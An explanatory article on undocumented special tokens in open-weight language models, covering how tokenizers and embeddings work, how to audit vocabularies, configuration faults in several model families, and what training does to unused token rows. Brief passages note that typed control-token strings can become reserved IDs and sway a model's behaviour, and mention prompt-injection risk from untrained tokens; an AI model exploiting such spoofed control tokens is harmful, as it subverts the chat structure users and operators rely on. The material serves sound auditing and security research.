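# Undocumented special tokens in open-weight language models: how they are found and how they affect behaviour

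## What special tokens are and when one counts as undocumented

A language model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, and its vocabulary is the numbered list of all the tokens it can use. Most are fragments of ordinary writing. Developers add others by hand, called special tokens, to mark such things as the end of a document or the start of a speaker's turn. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) defines special tokens as having an assigned meaning and says they "are not used simply to represent text".

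The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters for download, along with the tokenizer files that hold the vocabulary. Anyone can compare the special tokens in those files with the developer's documentation, and the two do not always match. An undocumented token is a special token, or a spare number in the vocabulary, whose existence or function the developer's public documentation does not explain. This definition covers several situations, and telling them apart requires knowing roughly how a message gets into a model and how a reply comes out.

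### From characters to scores

Qwen3-8B, an open-weight chat model from Alibaba's Qwen team, relies on a separate program, the tokenizer, to cut text into vocabulary entries. The team built the vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible values of a byte, joins the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in a large sample of text, adds the joined pair as a new entry, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Common strings end up as single entries, while rare ones stay in pieces. *Key Concepts*, a page of Qwen's documentation, lists 151,643 entries from this procedure and gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization".

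The 256 single bytes stay in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer can encode any text. When *One Byte, One Token* (2026) deleted every merged entry from the vocabulary of the newer Qwen3.8-27B, the model could still read text one byte at a time, though poorly before further training. Its sequences were about four times as long.

Every entry has an integer, its token ID, and integers are all the model receives. For each ID the model looks up a row in a large table of numbers, and that row is the token's input embedding. In Qwen's configuration file for Qwen3-8B the table has 151,936 rows of 4,096 numbers each, so the two-token message becomes two vectors of that length. The model's 36 layers transform those vectors, mixing in information from earlier positions, and the vector h at the last position serves to predict what comes next. A second table supplies an output embedding u for every entry.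 The model scores entry v by the dot product of its output embedding with h, then converts the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(u_v · h) / Σ_w exp(u_w · h)

The sum runs over every row of the table, whether or not any text can produce that row's ID. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends its ID to the sequence and starts again.

Some models use one table for both input and output, a design called tied embeddings, which saves parameters. In Qwen2-0.5B, where each row has 896 numbers, the table accounts for roughly 136 million of about half a billion parameters, and a second table would add as many again. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports tied embeddings for the two smallest models and separate tables for the rest. *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed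 291 open-weight repositories and found tied embeddings in 101. The choice matters for tokens that never appear in the training text. An untied input row gets a training signal only when its token appears in the text, whereas a tied row is also an output row, and every output row takes part in every prediction.

Chat software formats a conversation with a chat template, a fixed pattern of control tokens and text that turns the conversation into one token sequence. A control token is a special token that the model has learned to treat as structure. In Qwen's template, each turn consists of the control token im_start, the speaker's role, a line break, the message and the control token im_end. After the user's turn, the software adds another im_start and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. Generation stops when the model outputs im_end, which has ID 151645.

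### How special tokens get in, and why there are spares

Developers usually add special tokens after byte-pair encoding has finished. In Qwen, the learned entries fill IDs 0 to 151,642, and the special tokens begin at 151,643. This order is a convention, and some models don't follow it. *VectraYX-Nano* (2026) presents a small Spanish-language cybersecurity model whose 16,384-entry vocabulary begins with 27 hand-made symbols, followed by 16,357 entries from byte-pair encoding. A high ID therefore suggests that an entry is special but does not prove it.

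Mistral AI's documentation page *Control Tokens* explains why a developer would give a marker its own ID instead of writing it as ordinary text. Mistral's first tokenizer wrote the markers around a user's instruction as text, so each marker took up perhaps three tokens, and a user could break the template by typing the same characters into a message. From the second version on, Mistral introduced new token IDs for the markers during fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The developer's code inserts these IDs directly, and the tokenizer never produces them from a user's text. The markers' printed forms exist only so that people can refer to them. According to Mistral, a smaller benefit is that a marker with a single ID cannot merge with adjacent characters to produce a sequence that the model never met in training.

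Adding a token ID requires a new row in the embedding tables, a new tokenizer file, and changes to any software that assumes the old sizes. Developers avoid this work by reserving spare tokens in advance. Qwen's *Tokenization*, a note on the early Qwen-7B model, lists 205 spare special tokens, extra_0 to extra_204, for users to use as they like. Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, describe the practice as common to the main open-weight families, which reserve tokens during base-model training for use in later chat, tool-use and coding versions.

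Langlais and colleagues also object to reserving tokens for future uses. Many of those uses never arrive, so vocabularies fill up with untrained tokens, which the group regards as wasted space and an added risk of prompt injection (text that smuggles instructions into a model's input). For their own models, they recycled the last 19 entries from byte-pair encoding, reasoning that the last entries learned are also the least useful. This had a small drawback, since the word "catching" and the number 737 no longer had their own tokens. Within a few training steps, the model had begun to treat the recycled entries as structure, and their old meanings were essentially gone.

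The other reason for spare IDs is hardware. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, a user named yinanxu asked Qwen in *several concerns about tokenizer and model embedding* why the model had 151,936 embedding rows when its tokenizer had only 151,851 entries. The reply was that Qwen pads the table to a multiple of 128, which suits the matrix units of modern graphics processors, and that the extra rows are not in use. The learned entries, three control tokens and 205 numbered spares make 151,851, and 85 rows of padding bring the total to 1,187 times 128. Yang and colleagues give a slightly different reason for the same surplus in Qwen2, which is that it helps with distributed training, in which many processors share the work.

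### One marker, two encodings

Mistral's scheme depends on the tokenizer never turning typed text into a control token, but other tokenizers do make this conversion. In Qwen3, the im_start marker is a single reserved token with ID 151644, according to a vocabulary listing that a user posted in the Hugging Face forum thread *How to understand the special tokens?*. With its brackets and bars, the marker is also a string of twelve ordinary characters. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that a tokenizer can encode those characters either as the single reserved ID or as six ordinary subwords from the byte-pair vocabulary.

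Both versions decode to identical text, so a user's request and the server's log show the same string in either case. For the reserved ID, the model looks up a single row of the embedding table, row 151644, which post-training used at every genuine turn boundary. For the subword version, it looks up six other rows, for subwords it has also seen in all sorts of other text. This difference can change the model's behaviour, sometimes by a wide margin in the experiments of Zhan and colleagues.

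Whoever runs the tokenizer decides whether the written form of a special token becomes its reserved ID or ordinary subwords. vLLM, a common serving program, produces the reserved ID, while an option in Hugging Face's tokenizers splits the string into subwords. In its note on Qwen-7B, the Qwen team explains that its tokenizer originally treated such strings as plain text, which the team still calls the correct behaviour, but that it changed the default because the wider community expected otherwise. In the note's example, a line of code that prints the end-of-document marker becomes four IDs, including 151643, when the marker is treated as a special token, and eight IDs, none higher than 82,598, when it is treated as plain text.

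Researchers studying undocumented tokens need the token IDs to tell whether a special token was present, because a transcript cannot show this. A token's printed name does not itself affect the model, since the model never receives the name.

### Four things that "undocumented" can mean

OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models offer a documented case for comparison. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names their tokenizer, o200k_harmony, and gives its size as 201,088 tokens. The tokenizer extends GPT-4o's byte-pair vocabulary with tokens for a chat format called harmony. OpenAI explains that the format's special tokens mark where messages begin and end, and describes how the format sorts a model's output into channels for reasoning, tool calls and final answers. It has also released the tokenizer's code. As with Mistral's account of its markers, a reader can trace the special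 tokens from the tokenizer file to their purpose. However, this kind of documentation covers a family of tokens, and stating the total doesn't explain what each ID does.

In the mildest case, the tokenizer files list a token that the documentation leaves out. Qwen's *Key Concepts* page gives the vocabulary as 151,646 tokens, which is the learned entries plus three control tokens. The listing in the Hugging Face thread, from a Qwen tokenizer that includes the markers for Qwen3's reasoning passages, has 26 added entries. Nine of them appear on Qwen's page, counting the tags for tool calls and reasoning. The names of the other 17 suggest that they mark images, videos, regions of a picture, files and gaps in code. Qwen also makes vision and coding models, whose own documentation may well explain these tokens. Absence from one page is weak evidence, so calling a token undocumented requires first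 searching everything the developer has published.

The name of a numbered placeholder gives no clue to a function. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (Zhang, Tong et al., 2026) reports that MiniCPM5-2B has 478 such entries with "unused" in their names. These placeholders are often only spares, and they count as documented if the developer says so, as Qwen did for Qwen-7B. Otherwise, the name shows only what someone intended when they made the file, and a later training run can give the entry a function without anyone changing its name.

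Some embedding rows have no entry in the tokenizer. They have an ID but no name, and the tokenizer never produces that ID from text. The figures below for the first three models come from Zhang and colleagues, and those for the early Qwen model come from the exchange about padding.

| Model | Embedding rows | Tokenizer entries | Rows with no entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 | 248,320 | 248,077 | 243 |
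| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 200,064 | 200,061 | 3 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 130,560 | 130,560 | 0 |
| Early Qwen | 151,936 | 151,851 | 85 |

All four row counts are multiples of 128. Every row in MiniCPM5-2B has a name, including the rows that bring the table up to that multiple, which is why it has hundreds of placeholders and no nameless rows. Padding explains nameless rows well enough that one is not suspicious on its own. The number of nameless rows can also change between model generations while the table stays the same size. Qwen3-8B still has 151,936 rows, and if the forum listing's 26 added entries are all that model has, 267 of its rows have no name.

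In the last sense, an undocumented token is a trained token whose function nobody has stated. This sense is the most relevant to safety, because the token may have a learned effect that outsiders do not know to look for. It is also the hardest to establish, because it requires both evidence that training changed the token's vectors or its effect on output and a failed search for an explanation. Documents and tokenizer files cannot provide the evidence of training.

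The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) records an increase from three control tokens to 22. Two of the new tokens serve tool use, and the other 17 serve "other model capabilities", which that passage does not specify. Qwen2.5's files very probably give the names of these 17, because the first 22 added entries in the forum listing are the original three tokens, two tool-call tags, and 17 image, video and code markers. The files do not show whether a particular text-only Qwen model was ever trained on a video marker.

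A token can also have a meaningful name without having been trained. Liu and colleagues found that in Kimi-Linear-48B-Base, a base model, the chat tags that open a user's turn and end a message have input embeddings with a length below one millionth, compared with about 1 for ordinary tokens. They attribute embeddings this short to tokens that never appeared in pretraining, so these tags are apparently untrained in that checkpoint, although they look like control tokens in the file.

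### Why glitch tokens are a separate problem

People who search a vocabulary for odd entries soon find glitch tokens, the informal name for tokens that cause erratic output from a model, usually because they appeared too rarely in its training data. Most of them are rare text, though they are easy to mistake for hidden control tokens. Byte-pair encoding gives an entry to any string that is frequent in the sample used to build the vocabulary. If much of that sample comes from a few sources, some entries will hardly ever occur in the much larger body of text used to train the model.

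*From Where Words Come* (2026) analyses three coding models and separates known unused entries from learned tokens that look under-trained. The unused entries are reserved "unused" tokens in CodeGemma and rows above the known vocabulary in Qwen 2.5 Coder. In StarCoder2, the third model, 44% of the tokens in the least-trained 2% were variable names or parts of them, which the paper attributes to large code repositories that repeat the same names. In CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, most were words or characters in non-Latin scripts. Liu and colleagues found similar tokens in their survey, including Telugu and Basque word fragments in one of Nvidia's Nemotron models and Mongolian words in Falcon-H1.

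The learned vocabulary includes 256 single-byte tokens, 13 of which stand for bytes that never occur in valid UTF-8, the standard text encoding. Zhang and colleagues found those 13 still at their starting values in all four models they examined. These tokens are untrained, but nobody added them by hand and they don't mark structure.

A barely trained embedding can therefore belong to an unused placeholder, a chat tag in a base model or a fragment of source code. The tokenizer files usually distinguish the code fragment, which was produced by merges, from control tokens such as the placeholder and the chat tag, which were added by hand. The code fragment needs no documentation because its only purpose is to represent the text it spells.

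## Finding hidden entries in the tokenizer files

An open-weight model's tokenizer files are small enough to search on an ordinary laptop, without loading the model. The search can turn up a special token that the documentation leaves out, an ID with no name or an entry that no text can produce. A full audit has five steps:

1. List every vocabulary entry, including the tokens added by hand.
2. Compare the number of entries with the number of embedding rows.
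3. Set aside every special token that the documentation or the chat template explains.
4. Compare the tokenizer with those of related models.
5. Decode each ID to a string, encode that string and check that the same ID comes back.

### Listing and counting the entries

A repository may store the tokenizer in more than one format, so an auditor who opens only one file can easily miss special tokens. According to the Hugging Face forum thread *Doesn't gpt-oss use tiktoken?*, tokenizer.model holds no information about added tokens, so anyone who needs them should use tokenizer.json.

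Software that reads the right file may still report only part of it. Another forum thread, *How to determine if a token is special*, discusses the token that opens a message header in Meta's Llama 3.1. The model's tokenizer.json marks this token, ID 128006, as special, but the library's own list of special tokens omits it. Third-party lists can be even shorter. *tiktoken 3.5.1*, an independent Rust version of OpenAI's tokenizer library, gives a total of 256 special tokens for Llama 3 but names only eight. It lists 14 for Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, while the forum listing for Qwen has 26 added entries.

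Researchers who audit many models at once often identify special tokens by name. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, examined two dozen open-weight models and treated any token enclosed in angle or square brackets as special. This rule is quick to apply, but it would miss a control token with an ordinary name, such as "source_1", and it also includes strings that only look like control tokens, such as HTML tags.

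Other sorting rules give different totals. *QTOK* (Chelombitko, Safronov and Komissarov, 2024) describes a tool, Qtok, that sorts vocabulary entries into categories, starting from fixed lists of control tags. Qtok counts 265 control tokens for Llama 3, nine more than the total in the Rust library. The extra nine may be ordinary strings that resemble tags. The list of added tokens in tokenizer.json is a better starting point than any name pattern, although a person decided which entries to include and which to flag as special.

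Subtracting the number of tokenizer entries from the number of embedding rows gives the number of rows without a name. Even when the difference is zero, some entries may have no purpose, because some developers name their padding rows, as in MiniCPM5-2B. The difference is negative when the tokenizer has more names than the model has rows, in which case two names may share an ID.

### Explained tokens and sibling tokenizers

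Excluding the documented tokens requires a wide search because developers explain them in several places. The model card for DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, briefly describes the chat template and refers readers to two files in the repository for details. A chat template shows where a token goes in a conversation, which is often enough to infer its purpose. It doesn't help with tokens that ordinary chat never uses, such as the markers some models have for filling gaps in code.

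Comparing a tokenizer with those of related models, either from the same family or built by one developer on another's model, narrows the search considerably. Chelombitko and colleagues collected the tokenizers of 58 open models from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chat models, and found only 13 distinct ones. They counted a model and its fine-tuned versions as sharing a tokenizer because only the reserved tokens differed.

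Chelombitko and colleagues then grouped the models by vocabulary size and looked for tokens that only one tokenizer in a group contained. The 21 models with vocabularies of about 32,000 entries had 40,358 different tokens in total, and 54 of these appeared in only one tokenizer. Among 16 models with 100,000 to 152,000 entries, 22 of 198,487 tokens did. All of these unique tokens were reserved tokens except one, a run of 16 spaces. The reserved tokens included image markers, markers for gaps in code, numbered slots for reference documents and a long series of placeholders such as control_749.

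Comparing the two Mistral tokenizers in the study would leave an auditor with almost nothing but control tokens to examine. The earlier tokenizer has 8 control tokens, and the later one, from the Mixtral group, has 773. Of the other eleven categories that Qtok counts, ten have the same number of entries in both tokenizers, and the last differs by one.

The method depends on having a closely related model whose tokenizer can be compared. In a group of 12 models with vocabularies of roughly 50,000 to 64,000 entries, 8,514 tokens appeared in only one tokenizer. Chelombitko and colleagues attribute this largely to Falcon, the only model of its family in the group. Most of those tokens are presumably ordinary word pieces that the other tokenizers lack.

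Even between closely related models, the comparison reveals only differences in the tokenizer files. It will not reveal a placeholder that gained a function in training but kept its old name, or an unexplained token that the whole family shares.

### The round-trip test

Some entries exist in the vocabulary but never appear in tokenized text. Land and Bartolo look for them by decoding a token and encoding the result. If D(i) is the string for ID i, and E(s) is the list of IDs that the tokenizer produces from string s, then ID i passes when

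E(D(i)) = [i]

that is, when encoding returns the same ID and nothing else. Land and Bartolo call a token that fails unreachable, and they usually trace such failures to configuration errors or to conflicts between learned and hand-added tokens.

Many failures are harmless. The tokenizers of the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families have an entry for every possible byte as well as entries for ordinary characters. When a user types a common letter, the tokenizer returns the entry for the character, so the entry for the matching byte goes unused.

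The test does not work for tokens that hold only part of a character's bytes, because these do not decode to a valid string. Land and Bartolo exclude these tokens, and they list special tokens separately because software may deliberately stop users from typing those. A control token passes or fails the test depending on whether the tokenizer is set to recognise its written form, so an auditor has to record that setting.

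The tokenizer may also have worked differently during training, so a token that fails the test today may have been reachable then. In the tokenizer of OLMo, a family of open models, Land and Bartolo found over 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, many of which nevertheless appeared in the training data. This was partly because a change in version 0.14 of the tokenizer software made the same tokenizer files produce different IDs.

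### Configuration faults in five model families

The order in which a tokenizer processes text explains some of the faults that Land and Bartolo found. Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation* describes a pipeline in which a normalizer cleans up the text, a pre-tokenizer splits it into word-like pieces, and the main algorithm, such as byte-pair encoding, then turns each piece into vocabulary entries. A hand-added token therefore has to be matched whole before the pre-tokenizer can split it.

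In Google's Gemma and 01.AI's Yi, the pre-tokenizer split HTML tags that had been added to the vocabulary by hand as single tokens. Each tag was therefore encoded as several ordinary tokens, and its own ID went unused. The Gemma team released a fix after Land and Bartolo reported the problem. 01.AI advised Yi users to avoid the "fast" version of the tokenizer, one of two implementations then available. Yi also had three unreachable tokens containing Chinese phrases, one of them the name of Mao Zedong. Land and Bartolo call these tokens unusual but don't explain them.

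A fix in one program does not carry over to others, so llama.cpp, a separate program for running open-weight models, needed its own correction for Gemma's HTML tags. *llama : fix pre-tokenization of non-special added tokens (#8228)* made that correction and required users to convert their model files again. According to its description, Hugging Face's tokenizer for Gemma selects the token for 16 spaces over the tokens for longer runs, whereas SentencePiece, another tokenizer program, does not. The same ID could therefore pass the round-trip test in one program and fail it in the other.

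Cohere's Command R models had the largest group of unreachable tokens in the study, more than 1,400 emojis added by hand. Their embeddings indicated that none had been trained. Land and Bartolo, who both worked at Cohere, report no fix for these tokens. They traced a different emoji problem in the same vocabulary to an open-source program that converted pictures of flags on Wikipedia pages into text. They submitted a fix for that problem, which has been released.

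Stability AI's StableLM2 had the reverse error, with tokens passing the test when they should have failed. Stability AI had adapted an OpenAI tokenizer to split numbers into single digits, so the old entries for longer numbers should have been unreachable and untrained. They were untrained, but at first they passed the round-trip test as reachable because a configuration error affected the "slow" implementation. In that setup, an ordinary number in a user's message could give the model an ID that had never appeared in its training. The developers fixed the bug by disabling the slow version.

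This error is arguably worse than Command R's unused emojis, which mostly waste space. The round-trip test is more useful to an auditor who already knows what the result should be, because the passing result would have looked normal to anyone who didn't know that StableLM2 splits digits.

Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) announces a redesign of the Transformers library with a single fast backend, which should prevent such mismatches between the two implementations within the library. The redesign does not affect programs such as llama.cpp that have their own tokenizer code.

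StarCoder2, a family of code models from the BigCode project, has a fault that the round-trip test would miss because it involves a token missing from the vocabulary. The missing token represents the byte F1 (in hexadecimal), which can occur in valid text. When it does, the tokenizer substitutes the end-of-text token, so a stray character can insert a control token that signals the end of a document. To find this fault, an auditor has to encode every possible byte and check the resulting tokens. Land and Bartolo do not mention a fix.

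### A worked audit of gpt-oss-20b

A user named frreiss carried out the first two steps of the audit on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and posted the results on the model's Hugging Face page under the title *Tokenizer vocab size doesn't match model vocab size*. The model's configuration sets the vocabulary size at 201,088. The tokenizer files held 199,998 learned entries and 21 additional special tokens, a total of 200,019, so 1,069 IDs had no entry. The library's vocab_size setting included only the learned entries, so a program that relied on it would have missed the special tokens.

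frreiss asked OpenAI to add the missing entries because they could cause errors in constrained decoding, in which software restricts the model to certain outputs. A program that expects 200,019 tokens can fail if the model produces a higher ID.

OpenAI's tokenizer library has names for the 1,069 IDs, although from these files alone they look like the nameless padding in Qwen's models. In the o200k_harmony encoding, as *tiktoken 3.5.1* reproduces it, special tokens occupy every ID from 199,998 to 201,087. These 1,090 special tokens and the learned entries fill the table exactly.

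OpenAI's guide to the harmony format explains seven of the 1,090 tokens and gives their IDs. These seven mark the start and end of a message, the start of its content, the channel, the data type of a tool call, the call itself and the end of the model's response. The guide's table omits the startoftext and endoftext tokens, but their names make their purpose fairly clear. The name of every remaining token is just the word "reserved" and its ID.

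| Entries in gpt-oss-20b's vocabulary | Count |
|---|---|
| Learned by byte-pair encoding | 199,998 |
| Special, explained in OpenAI's guide | 7 |
| Special, with a meaningful name but not in the guide's table | 2 |
| Special, numbered placeholder | 1,081 |
| Total, equal to the configured vocabulary size | 201,088 |

Most of the placeholders are probably padding. The total is 1,571 times 128, and 1,075 of the placeholders form an unbroken run at the end of the table, where padding normally goes. The other six are harder to explain as padding because their IDs (200,000, 200,001, 200,004 and 200,009 to 200,011) fall between those of tokens that the model uses in every conversation. OpenAI may have left these six as spares when it laid out the format, or replaced more informative names before publication. The tokenizer files are consistent with either explanation.

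o200k_harmony extends o200k_base, the GPT-4o encoding. According to *tiktoken 3.5.1*, the encodings differ only in their special tokens, and o200k_base has just two, endoftext and endofprompt.

The comparison may also explain an extra entry in frreiss's thread, where another participant posted code that converts OpenAI's tokenizer to Hugging Face's format. The result had 201,089 entries, one more than the model has rows. ID 200,018 is endofprompt in the older encoding but a numbered placeholder in the newer one, so the conversion would have produced an extra entry if it kept both names. The round-trip test would not reveal the duplicate, since both names map to ID 200,018.

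OpenAI's program for formatting harmony conversations performs part of the round-trip test. In the source file *encoding.rs*, the function that inserts a control token first encodes the token's written form and reports an error unless the result is exactly one ID. Message text goes through a separate function that treats every string as ordinary text. An auditor who used this second function for the test would find all 1,090 special tokens unreachable, although the model receives several of them in every conversation.

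### Tokens that hint at unannounced features

Developers often prepare a vocabulary before they release the features it supports, so a new name in the files could reveal a planned feature. Few cases are well documented, and the clearest one began with a model's output. Land and Bartolo asked two of Mistral's closed models, for which the company did not then consistently publish tokenizer information, to repeat unusual strings. Mistral Large occasionally answered with special tokens, including a marker for tool calls and a placeholder named control_331.

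The tool-call marker and control_331 both later appeared in the tokenizer of Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from Mistral, which confirmed that the tokens existed. The marker's function is clear from its name, but the name control_331 doesn't indicate what that token does or why a model would produce it. This is better evidence that Mistral's open and closed models shared parts of a vocabulary than that anyone had discovered a secret feature.

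DeepSeek-V3.1 can answer with or without a reasoning passage. To turn reasoning off, the chat template places a closing "think" tag right after the marker for the assistant's turn, so the reply begins where a reasoning passage would have ended. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek V3.1*, which reproduces the model card, notes that V3 did not have this additional token. Comparing the two models' files would have pointed to the feature, but DeepSeek's announcement at release described both modes and the updated tokenizer and template. There seems to be no published account of anyone noticing the token before then.

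In OpenAI's formatting code, *encoding.rs* defines the seven markers listed in the guide and four that the guide does not mention, named refusal, untrusted, end_untrusted and meta_end. The untrusted and end_untrusted markers may be meant to enclose text that the model should not trust, such as the contents of a web page. A dedicated refusal token would interest safety researchers. But the file assigns no IDs to these four markers, and none of their names appears in the o200k_harmony vocabulary. The code also has a specific error message for markers that have no counterpart in the tokenizer. The names could be left over from another version of the format, or they could belong to some of the numbered placeholders.

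## What training does to a token that never appears in the data

Training lowers a model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. After each batch of text, the training software computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each of the model's numbers, and moves every number a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of the step. In an untied model, a token that never occurs in the text still has an input row and an output row, and training affects them very differently.

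### The input row shrinks or stays where it was

The model looks up a token's input embedding, which is a row of the embedding matrix, only when the token's ID occurs in the text. If the ID never occurs, the row affects no prediction, so its gradient is exactly zero at every step. The loss alone would leave the row at its random initial values.

Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks a model's numbers slightly at every step so that they don't grow too large. AdamW, the usual method for turning gradients into steps, multiplies each number by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. A row without a gradient undergoes only this shrinkage, so after T steps at a constant learning rate its length is

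‖e_T‖ = ‖e_0‖ (1 − ηλ)^T

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, each step removes 0.003% of the row's remaining length. Half the length is gone after roughly 23,000 steps. After 100,000 steps the remaining fraction is 0.99997^100,000, which is about e^−3, or 5%. The row still points in its original random direction, because decay scales all its numbers equally. The learning rate usually falls during training, in which case the remaining fraction is about e^−s, where s is the sum of the learning rate times the decay over all the steps.

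Liu and colleagues tested this formula on four small models with 4,096 vocabulary entries, 500 of which never appeared in the training text. With untied embeddings and a weight decay of 0.1, the 500 input rows shrank by the predicted factor to five significant digits. The run was short, so the rows still had about 41% of their original length. The rows stayed at a normal length when the researchers tied the embeddings or turned off weight decay for them.

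The same pattern appears in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model from the makers of OLMo with a training schedule of 5.13 trillion tokens. Liu and colleagues found 251 input rows with lengths below one millionth, 250 of them between 3.23 × 10^−12 and 3.50 × 10^−12. The published schedule implies a total decay exponent of 26 to 27, and the rows fit a value of about 26.3. Their lengths vary by about 1.6%, as expected for random starting vectors of this size. Decay would preserve that variation, but even occasional training on individual tokens would have disturbed it.

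None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data. That sample is less than 0.01% of the full schedule, so it can't rule out a few appearances elsewhere. The tight cluster of lengths is stronger evidence that the 250 tokens never appeared. The remaining row, with a length of 6.5 × 10^−7, may belong to a token that appeared briefly and then never again.

### The output row moves at every step

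The output row of the same token does receive a gradient, because the model scores every entry in the vocabulary each time it makes a prediction. If y is the correct next token and h is the hidden state, the vector from which the model makes its prediction, the loss is

L = −log p(y) = −u_y · h + log Σ_w exp(u_w · h)

Differentiating with respect to the output embedding of token v gives

∂L/∂u_v = (p(v) − 1[v = y]) h

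where 1[v = y] equals 1 if v is the correct token and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, the gradient is simply p(v)h, its predicted probability times the hidden state. A plain gradient step therefore changes the row by −ηp(v)h, which lowers the token's score in that context and in similar ones.

At each position, the rows for all the incorrect tokens move in the same direction, −h, by different amounts, where h is the hidden state at that position. Over a whole run, each row's movement is the sum of contributions from many hidden states. The rows for untrained tokens drift together to the extent that those hidden states share a direction. The unnamed padding rows drift in the same way.

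Earlier research called this shared push the "common enemy effect". *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) argues that the usual account is incomplete because it ignores the factor p(v). The gradients across the vocabulary sum to zero, so the pushes on the incorrect tokens together only balance the pull on the correct one. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 90%, the pushes on the incorrect tokens add up to 0.1h. A token with a probability of one in a million receives a push of one millionth of h. The push therefore weakens as training makes the token less likely.

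AdamW partly cancels this weakening, as Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, explain. It divides a running average of each number's gradient by a measure of that gradient's typical size. When a gradient is tiny but always has the same sign, both quantities are tiny, and the resulting step is close to the full learning rate. A small constant ε in the denominator limits the effect by multiplying the step by

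s / (s + ε)

where s is the typical size of the gradient. In the models that Han and colleagues studied, the median s in the output table was between 1.1 × 10^−8 and 7.8 × 10^−8. With the common setting ε = 10^−8, such a number keeps between 52% and 89% of its step. With ε = 10^−5, it would keep less than 1%.

Developers use both values of AdamW's epsilon. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on OLMo 2, records a change from 10^−5 to 10^−8. An untrained token's output row could have drifted much further in OLMo 2 than in its predecessor, although nobody appears to have compared them.

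Han and colleagues took their measurements while training existing models further, mostly on Korean text that lacked many of the tokens in the vocabulary. In five setups with untied embeddings, 35% to 51% of the numbers in the input table received no gradient, while every number in the output table received one. In five of six models, keeping the output numbers with the smallest gradients from drifting prevented 31% to 51% of the damage to the model's performance on its old material. Keeping the corresponding input numbers fixed made almost no difference.

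These results confirm the mechanism for tokens missing from later training data, but most of those tokens had already appeared in pretraining. There is less evidence from models trained from scratch. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) reports an experiment on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in which the embeddings of the rarest 20% of the vocabulary drifted away from the others first and the rest followed. Even those rare tokens appeared in the training data, however. Land and Bartolo call their account of the output side a working hypothesis, and they ran no controlled experiments on it in recent large models.

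Weight decay can shrink output rows as well, but the loss counteracts this. An output row of length zero would give its token a score of 0 in every context, which is higher than any negative score. Wherever that made the token too likely, the gradient would push the row away from zero. Liu and colleagues checked 979 tokens with near-zero input rows, all of which the tokenizer could produce from text, and 92% had output rows at least 0.3 times the median length. An untrained token can therefore have a near-zero input row and an output row of ordinary length.

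### One row for both jobs

With tied embeddings, an untrained token has one row that serves as both input and output. The gradient p(v)h reaches that row at every step, which keeps weight decay from shrinking it to zero. In Liu and colleagues' survey, none of the 101 tied models had a near-zero input row that text could reach, compared with 67 of the 190 untied models.

However, a row of normal length may not be a useful input. In a tied model, the training signal in an untrained token's row comes only from predictions where the token was the wrong answer, so training never gave the row a meaning as an input. The rows of untrained tokens received similar updates, so they should also point in similar directions, and the model may have trouble telling the tokens apart. The survey supports the claim about length, but the claim about direction rests mainly on the derivation.

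### Which developers apply decay to embeddings

Whether an untied input row shrinks depends on how weight decay is applied to embeddings, which model documentation often leaves out. Land and Bartolo describe three practices. The first OLMo models had no weight decay on embeddings. The research group EleutherAI trained its GPT-NeoX and Pythia models with decay only on weights used in the current step, which excludes the row of a token that never appears. OLMo v1.7 used decay on all weights, and OLMo 2 went back to excluding embeddings.

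| Model | Weight decay on embeddings | Untied input row of a token that never appears |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo v1 | None | Keeps its initial values |
| GPT-NeoX and Pythia | Only on weights used in the step | Keeps its initial values |
| OLMo v1.7 | On all weights | Shrinks |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | On all weights | Shrinks to about 3.4 × 10^−12 |
| OLMo 2 | None | Keeps its initial values |

An input row that keeps its initial values is not especially short. OLMo 2's starting values are random with a standard deviation of 0.02, so a row of 4,096 numbers starts with a length of about 1.28. Row length can therefore be a good sign of missing training in one model and useless in another.

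Sources disagree about whether weight decay is normally applied to embeddings. *OLMoE* (2024) describes leaving them out as common, whereas Liu and colleagues describe standard training software as applying decay to every matrix. The near-zero rows in 67 of 190 untied models suggest that decay on embeddings is at least widespread. Fine-tuned models inherit these rows from their base models, so the 67 models reflect fewer than 67 separate decisions to apply decay.

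OLMoE's developers tried training with and without weight decay on the embeddings and found only a minor difference in performance, slightly in favour of decay. However, average performance can hide what happens to rare tokens. *The Fair Language Model Paradox* (2024) reports that stronger weight decay disproportionately harms predictions of low-frequency tokens, even when the overall loss barely changes. That finding concerns weight decay in general and doesn't isolate the effect of decaying the embeddings.

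### How an unused token gets trained by accident

A token can appear in the training data without the developer intending it. Land and Bartolo found signs of training in "mask", a special token that models writing text from left to right don't need. Mask tokens come from an older kind of language model that learns by filling in hidden words. Code and tutorials for those models contain the token's written form, including its brackets. If the tokenizer that prepares the training data converts this string to the special ID, the code and tutorials become training examples for the token.

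The input row then receives a gradient whenever the ID occurs, and the output row is pulled toward hidden states as well as pushed away from them, because the token is sometimes the correct answer. The model presumably learns how the string appears in programming material. It does not learn to treat the token as an instruction to fill in a word, since nobody trained it on that task. Land and Bartolo give this only as the likely cause, and confirming it would require counting the special ID in the tokenized training data.

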